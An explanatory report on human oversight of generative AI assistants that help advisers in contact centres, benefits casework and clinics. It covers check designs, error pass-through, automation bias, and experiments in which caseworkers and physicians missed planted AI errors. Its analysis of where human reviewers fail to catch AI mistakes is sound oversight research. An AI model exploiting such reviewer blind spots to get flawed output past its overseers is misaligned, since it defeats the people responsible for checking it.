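# Human oversight of generative AI that assists staff in live customer service and advice work

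## What AI assistants do during a customer conversation, and where people check them

A live assistant is a generative AI tool that gives staff answers, draft replies or notes during a conversation with a customer. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to write new text one word at a time. The customer deals only with an adviser, the member of staff handling the call or chat, who could be a call-centre agent, a benefits caseworker, a debt counsellor or a nurse. The tool's answers and drafts are suggestions, which the adviser may use, edit or ignore.

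About one US contact centre in five (21%) uses a live assistant during calls, according to *The Inner Circle Guide to AI-Enabled Agent Assistance* (2026), published by the analyst firm ContactBabel and sponsored by Enghouse, which sells such software. A further 72% of centres planned to introduce one within two years, the highest planned take-up among the fourteen uses of AI in the survey. ContactBabel interviewed only 207 centres for *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers’ Guide*, so even if all of them answered this question and formed a random sample, the 21% would have a margin of error of five or six percentage points either way. The survey counts centres that have the tool, not calls in which anybody used it, and it provides little evidence about clinics or advice charities.

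### A benefits enquiry by phone

A college student might ring a helpline to ask whether she can get SNAP, the US programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. Nava PBC's *Refining an AI chatbot that cites its sources* uses this question as an example. It describes a chatbot that Nava PBC, a US public benefit corporation, built for staff who help people claim benefits. Without such a tool, staff might write down a client's questions, go away to search, and read the answers back later, as a caseworker recalls in Nava PBC's *Assistive Chatbot*.

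The adviser types the question into the tool while the student waits. Other products transcribe the call live and search using the transcript, so the adviser doesn't have to type. ContactBabel describes systems that start the search when the adviser says a stock phrase, such as "I'll just look that up for you".

A language model on its own answers from its training text. This is risky in benefits work because the rules differ from state to state and change over time. Nava PBC's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* gives the example of someone in California who gets the Texas requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the AI first looks up passages in chosen documents and then writes its answer from them. Nava chose the official manuals that caseworkers train on.

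Some of those manuals run past a thousand pages, so the developers split them into chunks beforehand. A separate program, the embedding model, turns the question and each chunk into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The closer a chunk's list is to the question's, the higher the chunk scores for relevance. Nava's embedding model took in only about 500 words at a time and ignored the rest, which limited chunk size. The highest-scoring chunks then go to the language model along with the question. Nava instructs the model to answer only from the chosen documents, and to reply that it doesn't know if they don't contain the answer.

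The adviser now sees a short answer in plain language and quotations from the manual with links. The language model returns document and paragraph numbers as sources for its answer, and ordinary software copies the text across. The model therefore cannot invent the wording of a quotation, but the quotation can still be the wrong passage. In one of Nava's examples, an adviser asked about the Earned Income Tax Credit. The answer was about that credit, but the quotation underneath came from material on the Child Tax Credit, a different programme. The adviser would have to read the quotation as well as the answer to see the mismatch.

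Which of the two happens depends on how much time staff have. "We only have two minutes at a time to put people on hold," one adviser told Nava PBC, and callers sometimes give up when asked to hold again. The chatbot's first version quoted whole 500-word chunks, which could start partway through one topic and end partway through another, and staff on the phone had no time to read them. Splitting the manuals by paragraph made the quotations readable but the answers worse, because the model had less context for choosing passages and writing answers. The team ended up giving the model long sections and showing the adviser only the most relevant paragraphs from them.

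A good quotation lets staff check whether the answer matches the source, but not whether the source is current. Caseworkers in Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) wanted a "last updated" date on every answer because they feared passing on old rules.

The adviser then speaks to the student, who never sees the quotation. The adviser's reading of it is therefore the last point in the call at which anyone is likely to catch a mistake.

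### Other functions, and the time they leave for checking

AI assistants have several functions besides looking up answers in a knowledge base, as in the SNAP call. In written chat, the most common is suggesting replies. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a large software firm where a tool built on one of OpenAI's GPT models monitored customer chats and suggested replies to support agents. The agents remained responsible for the conversation and could ignore or edit the suggestions. ContactBabel reports that AI now suggests replies to staff in 27% of US web chats.

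Transcription and form filling happen more in the background. In the same survey, 59% of centres transcribe calls with AI and 26% use AI to fill in forms or start processes, which matters because agents in 40% of centres use four or more applications during a call. After calls, 49% of centres use AI to draft notes and summaries, more than twice the share that uses in-call assistance. In public benefits work, the tools have developed in a different order. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) lists five tools that Nava had developed by December 2025. Of these, the chatbot had finished its pilot, a form filler and a document checker were in pilots, and the call-notes summariser was still a proof of concept.

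A mistake in a note takes longer to have an effect than a mistake in an answer. The customer may never hear it, but the next adviser reads the note as the record of what happened, and some centres also email the summary to the customer.

The time available for checking varies between channels. On the phone, advisers have only the length of a pause or a hold. Chat allows more time because customers expect some delay while the adviser types, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that agents may handle several chats at once and so spend that time on other customers. ContactBabel finds that 22% of web chats last more than ten minutes, against 15% of phone calls, and attributes the difference to typing and multitasking. Email allows hours or days, yet live assistants are rarest there: staff write 97% of emails without AI, and only 2% start from an AI draft. After-call notes allow more time than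 a live call but less than an email, because the customer has gone but others are still waiting. Work after the call takes up 18% of the average call's total time, and managers hope to reduce it.

### Five places for a human check

Human oversight means the arrangements by which people can notice, correct or stop an AI system's errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight has to be deliberate, which means an organisation must give named people the job, train them and leave them time for it. Those people must understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. The paper warns of an illusion of control where staff carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm. It also separates real-time oversight, which deals with single outputs before they do harm, from slower layers in which developers look for patterns over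 days or weeks and compliance officers enforce the rules. Designers of live assistants have put the real-time check in five different places.

The SNAP call and the software firm's chats both use an *adviser check*, in which the adviser alone sees the AI's suggestion during the conversation and decides whether the customer gets it. Nobody has to wait for a second reviewer, and the employer doesn't have to pay for one. ContactBabel recommends this check, arguing that a live agent in the loop lowers the risk of an incorrect or damaging response, but its guide doesn't measure by how much.

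Under *second-person approval*, a supervisor reviews the AI's suggestion before the adviser sees it. *Introducing Caddy* describes an assistant for customer service advisers that works this way. The adviser sees an answer only if a supervisor approves it, and otherwise gets the supervisor's comments. The supervisor can reject a wrong answer, and the adviser can decline to use one that was approved. However, the supervisor has to spend time on every question, and the adviser and customer wait longer.

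*Selective review* holds only the riskier suggestions for a second person, who can block them. Most suggestions go straight to the adviser, who checks them alone. A rule or a score sorts them, perhaps by topic, by the money at stake or by some measure of the model's uncertainty. Gaube and colleagues describe something close to this, in which an operator monitors single outputs and a domain expert reviews borderline cases. Selective review depends on accurate sorting, because only the adviser checks a wrong answer that scores as safe.

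In the *reversed design*, the person does the work and the AI checks it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The clinician types notes, a diagnosis or a prescription into the patient's record, and a language model reviews what she has written so far each time she leaves an important field. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts her, and she must view and acknowledge it before continuing, but the decision remains hers.

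Penda took several attempts to find the right moment to give clinicians feedback. An earlier version gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The team then tried running the review when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it uncomfortable to take them back. Penda also had to adjust the threshold for red alerts, because clinicians may start to ignore alerts that come too often. At first, gaps in the patient's history set off so many red alerts that Penda relaxed the standard.

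A *supervised agent* is an AI system that talks to the customer itself while a staff member watches and can take over. This arrangement gives staff the least control over the wording. The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba has tried it in its customer service. The staff member sees each message at about the same time as the customer, so they can stop the next message but can at best correct one that has already gone out. Handing a conversation over from the AI to a person is called escalation.

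Ordinary chatbots, which work without an adviser watching, already handle 18% of US web chats, according to ContactBabel. They differ from all five designs because the only person who reads the answer is the customer, who asked because she did not know it. Escalation to a human agent still exists, and in a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026), 87% called that option essential when companies use generative AI for service. But escalation that depends on the customer asking helps only those who suspect something is wrong, and a fluent wrong answer gives them little reason to. Error rates for unattended chatbots do not show how many of the same errors an adviser would have caught.

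### How a check fails

*Error pass-through*, the share of wrong suggestions that reach the customer uncorrected, measures how well the human check works. If a tool makes 200 suggestions, 20 of them wrong, and advisers catch 12 of the errors, the other eight reach customers. Error pass-through is then 40%, although only 4% of all the suggestions misled a customer. The two percentages can move in opposite directions. If a better tool makes 5 errors in 200 and advisers, having come to trust it, catch only one, pass-through doubles to 80% while the share of suggestions that mislead a customer falls to 2%. That share, which is the tool's error rate multiplied by pass-through, is what matters to customers. An unattended chatbot has a pass-through of 100% at the moment of answering, because nobody checks its answers before the customer sees them.

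*Overreliance*, which psychologists also call automation bias, is following a suggestion that is wrong. For example, an adviser might read out the tax-credit answer without noticing that its quotation belongs to another programme. Accepting a suggestion without checking it does not count as overreliance if the suggestion is right, so overreliance is hard to see in daily work unless somebody knows independently which suggestions were wrong.

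*Underreliance* is the opposite fault, rejecting or ignoring a suggestion that is right. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports an expert panel's review of 1,000 AI outputs behind red alerts in a randomised trial at Penda's clinics. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel rated 918 of the outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but found the clinicians' choice unjustified in 716 cases. Not all of this is underreliance, since advice can be safe and appropriate without every part of it being necessary, and a busy clinician may reasonably follow only part of it.

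*Deskilling*, the loss of the ability to do or judge the work without the AI, happens more slowly. An adviser who has spent a year reading out the chatbot's answers on student eligibility may no longer be able to answer the question herself when the system goes down. She may also have stopped noticing when an answer leaves out an exemption that applies to the caller, which weakens the adviser check even when the system is running.

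## The reasoning for and against relying on a human check

Having advisers check the AI's suggestions protects customers only if the advisers can sometimes tell that a suggestion is wrong. In principle they can, because they have information the AI lacks, and they can act on it while the customer is still there.

### What the adviser can add

The student who rings about SNAP might mention late in the call that she has a small child, which can change whether a student qualifies. If the adviser typed the question before hearing this, the answer won't take the child into account. Psychologists call such cases "broken legs", after an example by Paul Meehl. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict better.

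The adviser also hears how the customer takes the answer. If the customer pauses, or mentions that somebody said something different last year, she may go back to the manual. She can also ask the customer another question or reword her question to the AI. Her employer can hold her to account for what she tells people, which gives her a reason to be careful but also means she may get the blame.

A human check can catch AI errors because people and AI often make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, which included checking facts and spotting unsafe plans. Panels of three people working without help got 62.5% right, and the AI model Sonnet got 65.3%. On 12.7% of all the questions, the panel was right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would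 have scored 78%. In practice nobody always knows, and people who saw the AI's help corrected fewer of its errors than people who worked without it. The raters had no customer to listen to or question, so the study doesn't measure the human advantages that matter most on a helpline.

### Why she may miss the error

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. If human judgement isn't good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see how the operator can know which decision to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An adviser is in much the same position when she asks the AI about student eligibility because she doesn't know the rule.

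The usual argument for relying on a human check is that judging an answer is easier than producing one. An adviser who has never learned the tax-credit rules can still see that the quotation given with an answer is about a different credit. But the adviser can catch only errors that show on the screen. If the answer and the quotation both leave out an exemption, only someone who already knows about the exemption will notice that it is missing.

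Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people working with automated aids. They found that both experts and novices monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. In their account, automation bias also includes overlooking a problem because the aid didn't point it out. They attribute both complacency and bias largely to people shifting their attention from a source that has usually been right to other tasks. An adviser on a call has to listen, type and keep the conversation going, which leaves less attention for checking the AI's output.

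Errors may also be too rare to keep an adviser alert. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. This applies only partly to advisers, because they read and use each suggestion instead of only watching a display. Baggage screening is a closer comparison because screeners actively search every image. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, explains that people who rarely find a target often miss it when it is there. Some airports therefore insert fake threats into the X-ray images. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors in AI output in the same way. Bainbridge warned against raising the failure rate artificially, because operators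 would stop trusting the system. On a live call, a planted error could also reach a customer.

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a language model's wrong answers usually read like its right ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Participants often missed the defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks or misread the evidence. Experience may not prevent this. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and sometimes treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. An adviser could easily treat a quotation similarly, as proof that an answer is correct, and she has less time than a programmer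 to look further.

Mitchell and colleagues add that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the longer people rely on AI, the less able they become to judge it. Bainbridge had already noted that following a computer's advice gives the operator no practice, and that the first people to monitor an automated plant draw on skills from running it by hand, which their successors won't have. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an AI agent takes actions for the user to authorise. By that reasoning, their warning applies more to a supervised agent than to a live assistant that quotes the manual, which is fairly close to a search engine.

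Ben Green's (2021) objection concerns the employer more than the adviser. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. He also argued that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt faulty tools and avoid responsibility for the harm. A helpline manager could make the same mistake by accepting a weak live assistant because a person checks everything it produces.

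This is a good argument against using the check as an excuse, but a poor reason to remove it, because without the adviser every wrong suggestion would reach the customer. Green proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review. For a live assistant, the natural evidence would be a measurement, taken before launch, of how often advisers pass its errors on to customers.

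### When the AI helps, and when the check does

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly difficult aims of oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. A simple model shows how a live assistant can improve an adviser's answers without achieving synergy.

Let *h* be the share of questions that the adviser answers correctly on her own. With the AI, she answers a share *r* correctly when its suggestion is right, and a share *w* when its suggestion is wrong. If a share *p* of the suggestions are right, her accuracy with the AI is:

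*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*

The AI helps if this is greater than *h*. Provided that she does better with right suggestions than with wrong ones, that means:

*p* > (*h* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*)

The top of the fraction is the accuracy she loses when a wrong suggestion displaces her own judgement, and the bottom is the gap between her accuracy with right suggestions and with wrong ones. In an invented example, she gets 70% right alone, 90% with a right suggestion and 40% with a wrong one, so the AI has to be right more than 60% of the time to be worth using. If better checking raised the 40% to 55%, that threshold would fall to about 43%.

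Passing this threshold does not prove that the check works. On a topic she barely knows, an adviser might get 40% of questions right alone, 95% with a right suggestion and 10% with a wrong one. If 85% of suggestions are right, her accuracy with the AI is about 82%, twice what she manages alone. But in 1,000 questions she corrects 15 of the 150 wrong suggestions and turns about 43 of the 850 right ones into wrong answers. Customers would have got slightly more right answers if the suggestions had gone to them unchecked. An employer who sees accuracy rise after introducing a live assistant therefore can't conclude that advisers are catching its errors. The tool may help most on the topics where the adviser is least able to check it.

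*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this. When the AI is more accurate than the person, and any answer they agree on is final, the pair beats the AI alone only if the person is right more often than wrong when she overrules it.

In Campagner and colleagues' data, only three of seven clinical studies met the standard for synergy. In a study of knee scans, radiologists were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with a simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 202 times when it was right and 238 times when it was wrong. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI weakens people's habit of correcting it, but their counts point more to stubbornness. In all four studies without synergy, clinicians wrongly kept their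 own answer more than five times as often as they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. However, these clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. An adviser who looks something up because she doesn't know it has no answer to defend, so she is more likely to rely too much on the AI than to wrongly reject its answer.

The formula's inputs can change together. As the AI improves, *w* falls, but the adviser may also check less, which would raise *p*. The formula also counts every mistake equally, although wrongly telling someone that she can't get food benefits is worse than giving her the wrong opening hours.

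*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds a reason why weak AI can make people less accurate even when it provides some useful information. In its model, people treat the AI's view as independent of their own when both partly come from the same knowledge, so they count the shared evidence twice. The AI helps however weak it is if the measure of overlap is below one half. Above that, a weak AI does harm, and the AI has to be more capable to help as the overlap grows. For example, an adviser who half remembers a rule from an old manual, and then sees the AI quote that manual, may mistake the quote for independent confirmation.

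### Adding a second checker

A supervisor's second check can catch some of the wrong suggestions that an adviser misses. If each person catches 70% of wrong suggestions and they fail independently, both miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so together they catch 91%. Cymek gives the same calculation, but warns that people who check the same work are rarely completely independent.

Shared sources can undo much of the gain from having a second person check. Imagine that 20 of every 100 wrong suggestions come from an outdated manual page that both people trust, so neither catches them. Each person catches 70 of the other 80. If they are independent on those 80, about 21 of the 100 errors get past both of them, compared with 9 if they were independent on all 100. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies the same principle to doctors who use a language model as a second reader, arguing that the model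 adds safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the doctor for the same reasons.

People may also try less hard when somebody else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. In Cymek's experiments, participants searched images for rare targets, alone or as one of two inspectors. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent significantly less time searching. Teams still found more targets than people working alone, so the second check helped, but less than the multiplication suggests. With second-person approval, the adviser is in the second inspector's position and has good reason to read an approved suggestion less carefully.

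A second checker also rejects some correct suggestions. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct suggestions, and either can block one, nearly 10% of them never reach the customer.

One way to keep judgements independent is to collect them before anyone sees anyone else's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares ordinary AI advice with an arrangement in which a person and the AI decide separately and a second person settles disagreements. Where the AI was weak and people were accurate, advice could compete with this arrangement only if the person receiving it was generally sceptical but could still recognise the rare cases in which the AI was right and she was wrong. She doesn't need to recognise those cases when the judgements are separate. Separate judgements would be hard to arrange on a helpline, though, because the adviser would have to answer the question before looking it up.

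### The reviewers' time

Second-person approval also needs enough supervisors. Suppose a helpline's advisers send 60 questions an hour for approval and each review takes two minutes. Two supervisors would have to review full time to keep up. If 75 questions arrive in one hour, 15 are left waiting, which would take the pair 15 minutes to clear. They have no spare time to do this when demand returns to 60, so the delay lasts until demand falls below that. Questions also arrive unevenly, and supervisors can't use idle time in a quiet period to review questions that haven't arrived yet. A third supervisor would raise capacity to 90 questions an hour, but in a normal hour the three would be idle for a third of their time.

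Selective review reduces this load, but the saving depends on more than the tool's average accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. On the invented helpline, that would mean 47 minutes of review per hour with the first system and 36 with the second.

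People who are less accurate than an AI overall can still improve its results if they check the right items. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and people 75.1%. On the items where the AI's confidence was low, however, it was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Passing only those items to people gave better results than using the AI alone, though the gain is probably overstated because the researchers used a cut-off at which combined accuracy was highest. But when Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human-AI pairings, even the best sorting rule for each gave results that averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the person and the AI. A manager who wants to cut reviews from 60 an hour to 20 first needs evidence that most of the tool's mistakes will be among the 20.

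## Experiments that give staff wrong suggestions

Error pass-through is hard to measure on a working helpline because people rarely know which suggestions were wrong. In experiments, researchers choose the suggestions themselves, so they can compare how staff perform with a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none.

### Food-benefit questions with a fixed error rate

The experiment in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the student's SNAP call. Between May and July 2025, the researchers gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles an online test of 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, and the researchers asked them not to use Google, a chatbot or any other help. A randomly chosen 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw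 a chatbot's suggestion with each question.

The questions reflect mistakes that government agencies often make with SNAP. GPT-4 drafted the questions, specialists in auditing SNAP cases revised them, and at least two of these specialists confirmed each answer. In one question, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Only older or disabled clients can deduct this cost, and a card on the screen gives the client's age and disability status.

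The suggestions appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing, but the researchers had picked them beforehand. They collected answers from two OpenAI models and, with SNAP experts, chose the most helpful right answer to each question. Where the models had also given wrong answers, the team chose the most plausible one. By swapping right answers for wrong ones, they could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%. The results should therefore stay relevant longer than those from a test of one model, although newer models may make mistakes that are easier or harder to spot.

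Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. Those whose chatbot was right 53% to 73% of the time got 57%. Those with a chatbot that was 80% to 93% accurate got 73%, and those with one that was 96% to 100% accurate got 76%. The difference between these last two groups could easily be chance, since they had only 17 and 51 caseworkers respectively.

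Even poor chatbots helped on average. But in all three groups, caseworkers would have done better still by following every suggestion. The chatbots in the three groups were right about 63%, 87% and 98% of the time, weighting each version by the number of caseworkers who saw it. Caseworkers' accuracy was lower by about 6, 13 and 22 percentage points.

Caseworkers' accuracy rises with the chatbot's until the chatbot is right about 80% of the time. It then starts to lag behind the chatbot's, and the gap is widest when the chatbot is right more than 90% of the time. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". With the best chatbots, only about two suggestions in 100 were wrong, but caseworkers got about 24 questions in 100 wrong, so at least 21 of those 24 mistakes must have come after a correct suggestion. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still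 answered only 65% correctly, compared with 22% for caseworkers without a chatbot.

Urging staff to trust the chatbot more would have helped in this test, but only because most of its suggestions were right. Caseworkers couldn't tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Caseworkers followed suggestions about as often regardless of the chatbot's quality, and those who had followed it more often were more likely to follow it again.

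Laypeople in an older experiment adjusted only a little more to the accuracy of a prediction tool. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) reports that they agreed with the tool about 75% of the time when the researchers put its accuracy at 60%, and 82% of the time when the figure was 95%.

The suggestions made no clear difference to speed. Caseworkers typically took 37 seconds a question with them and 38 without. These times leave out much of the work of using a live assistant, because nobody had to type a question or reword it after a poor answer. The suggestions also came without quotations from the manual, so caseworkers had no source to read. At under 40 seconds a question, the whole test lasted about half an hour, too short to show whether staff check less after months with a tool that is usually right.

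Halfway through, an attention check told caseworkers to pick a particular wrong answer, and 37% didn't. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because caseworkers have competing demands on their attention at work too. Leaving them out changes little, so carelessness doesn't explain the plateau. Those who passed scored 50% without suggestions, and 59%, 76% and 77% with the three grades of chatbot.

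### What a wrong suggestion costs

An average over a whole test combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of incorrect ones. To separate the two, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen an incorrect suggestion. Caseworkers answered 38% of these questions correctly without a suggestion, 73% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with an incorrect one.

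Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion thus gave a wrong answer 81.5% of the time. Some may have rejected the suggestion and then picked a different wrong answer, so they followed wrong suggestions at most 81.5% of the time. Caseworkers with no suggestion got 62% of the same questions wrong, so the wrong suggestions raised the error rate by about 20 percentage points.

The harm was greatest where caseworkers knew most. The last column of the table shows how often the AI has to be right before it helps more than it hurts. These values are calculated from the paper's data using the earlier formula, (*h* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*), and the paper does not report them.

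| Questions | Number | Right with no suggestion (*h*) | Right after a right suggestion (*r*) | Right after a wrong suggestion (*w*) | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

On easy questions, a right suggestion adds about 10 points and a wrong one subtracts 45, so the AI has to be right about four times out of five to avoid doing harm overall. On hard questions, a right suggestion adds 45 points and a wrong one subtracts only 9, because the caseworker would probably have been wrong anyway. An AI that was right only one time in five would still help slightly on hard questions.

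The chatbot that Nava built for caseworkers answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, and 76% when the researchers turned them into open questions, which are closer to what an adviser would type. Both scores are far above the threshold for hard questions, but only the first is above the threshold for easy ones. However, the chatbot probably does better than its average on easy questions, because the models produced fewer wrong answers to those.

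The thresholds are rough. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, and which questions were included depended on the models' mistakes, so they aren't a fair sample of what clients ask. The researchers also sorted questions by how well the caseworkers without suggestions had answered them, so a question could count as easy because several of these caseworkers guessed right. This makes unaided accuracy look too high on easy questions and too low on hard ones, which pushes the two thresholds apart. Dropping the caseworkers who failed the attention check gives 86% and 16%, so the contrast doesn't depend on them.

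The caseworkers also couldn't look anything up, which is a bigger difference from real work. In the study's survey, 45% said they used Google more than once a day. With a search engine, a manual or a colleague to ask, they would presumably have got more than 49% right, and the AI would have had to be more accurate to improve on that.

Three questions appeared in every version of the test, so comparisons based on them are more reliable. Caseworkers got 58% right without a suggestion, 82% with a right one and 25% with a wrong one. By the same formula, the AI would have to be right about 59% of the time to help on these questions.

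In four of the 45 questions, such as the one about medical travel, the right answer depended on the client details on the card. Caseworkers got 33% of these right alone but only 7% after a wrong suggestion, even though the relevant fact was on the screen. On the other questions, they got 51% right alone and 20% after a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers might be less likely to overlook a disability if the caller had just mentioned it than if it were listed on a card, but four questions in a written test can't show whether that's true.

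Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot for questions with serious consequences, such as eligibility. But serious questions can also be hard, and a ban would then take away the help that caseworkers need most. Judging by the break-even figures, it may be better to separate questions by whether staff already know the answer. An adviser who types her own questions already does roughly this, because she has little reason to ask about a rule she is sure of. A tool that listens to the call and shows suggestions unasked removes that protection.

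An employer may also want to keep mistakes below a fixed limit, which is a stricter aim than doing more good than harm. Tajima estimates from a simulation that AI would have to be right at least 89% of the time to keep inexperienced nurses' errors on complex tasks under 10%. The main version of the simulation assumes that a nurse who ignores the AI is always right, and its data on reliance come from crowdworkers predicting the results of speed dates. The first assumption matters because the caseworkers still got about a quarter of the questions wrong with chatbots that were almost perfect, so on questions this hard no improvement in the AI alone would have brought their errors under 10%.

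### Wrong drafts and diagnoses in health care

Advisers often get a draft to send instead of an answer to read out, and they can edit a draft without noticing its errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained serious errors. One got the name of a medicine wrong, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

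PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, or an error pass-through of about 67% in the terms used for live assistants. At least 65% of the physicians missed each of the four errors, and only one physician corrected them all, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

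Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least one in five must have edited the draft but left the error in. An employer who counts edits as evidence of checking would wrongly conclude that these physicians had checked the draft.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. Yet more than one draft in five was faulty, which is a high rate for a tool in daily use. If rarer errors are harder to catch, as they are in baggage screening, physicians might miss a larger share of the errors from a more accurate tool.

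Every physician in the study saw the drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the child's diabetes when writing their own reply. The outdated vaccine advice was also harder to catch than the misspelt medicine, which a careful reader could spot from the text alone.

Training people and letting them choose whether to consult the AI don't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that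 got unaltered recommendations.

According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, the drop on the altered ones was about twice the overall drop. The trial had no group working without AI, so it measures how much the errors lowered scores, but not whether physicians would have done better without the tool. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a way to reduce the harm in a further trial with 72 physicians.

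Experience helps more in some jobs than in others. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, years of experience made little difference to accuracy. They cover a dozen or more benefit programmes, so four years in the job may include few cases like the ones in the test, whereas radiologists read mammograms repeatedly.

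Wrong suggestions also mislead nurses. Tajima cites a study by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 physicians and nurses judged skin damage around wounds. Correct AI advice raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, and wrong advice made decisions significantly less accurate. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used AI predictions to help rate how worried they were about patients. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. Their performance collapsed when the predictions were badly wrong, even if the screen also showed data that contradicted the predictions. These tools gave a judgement or a percentage rather than written text, so the effect doesn't depend on fluent language.

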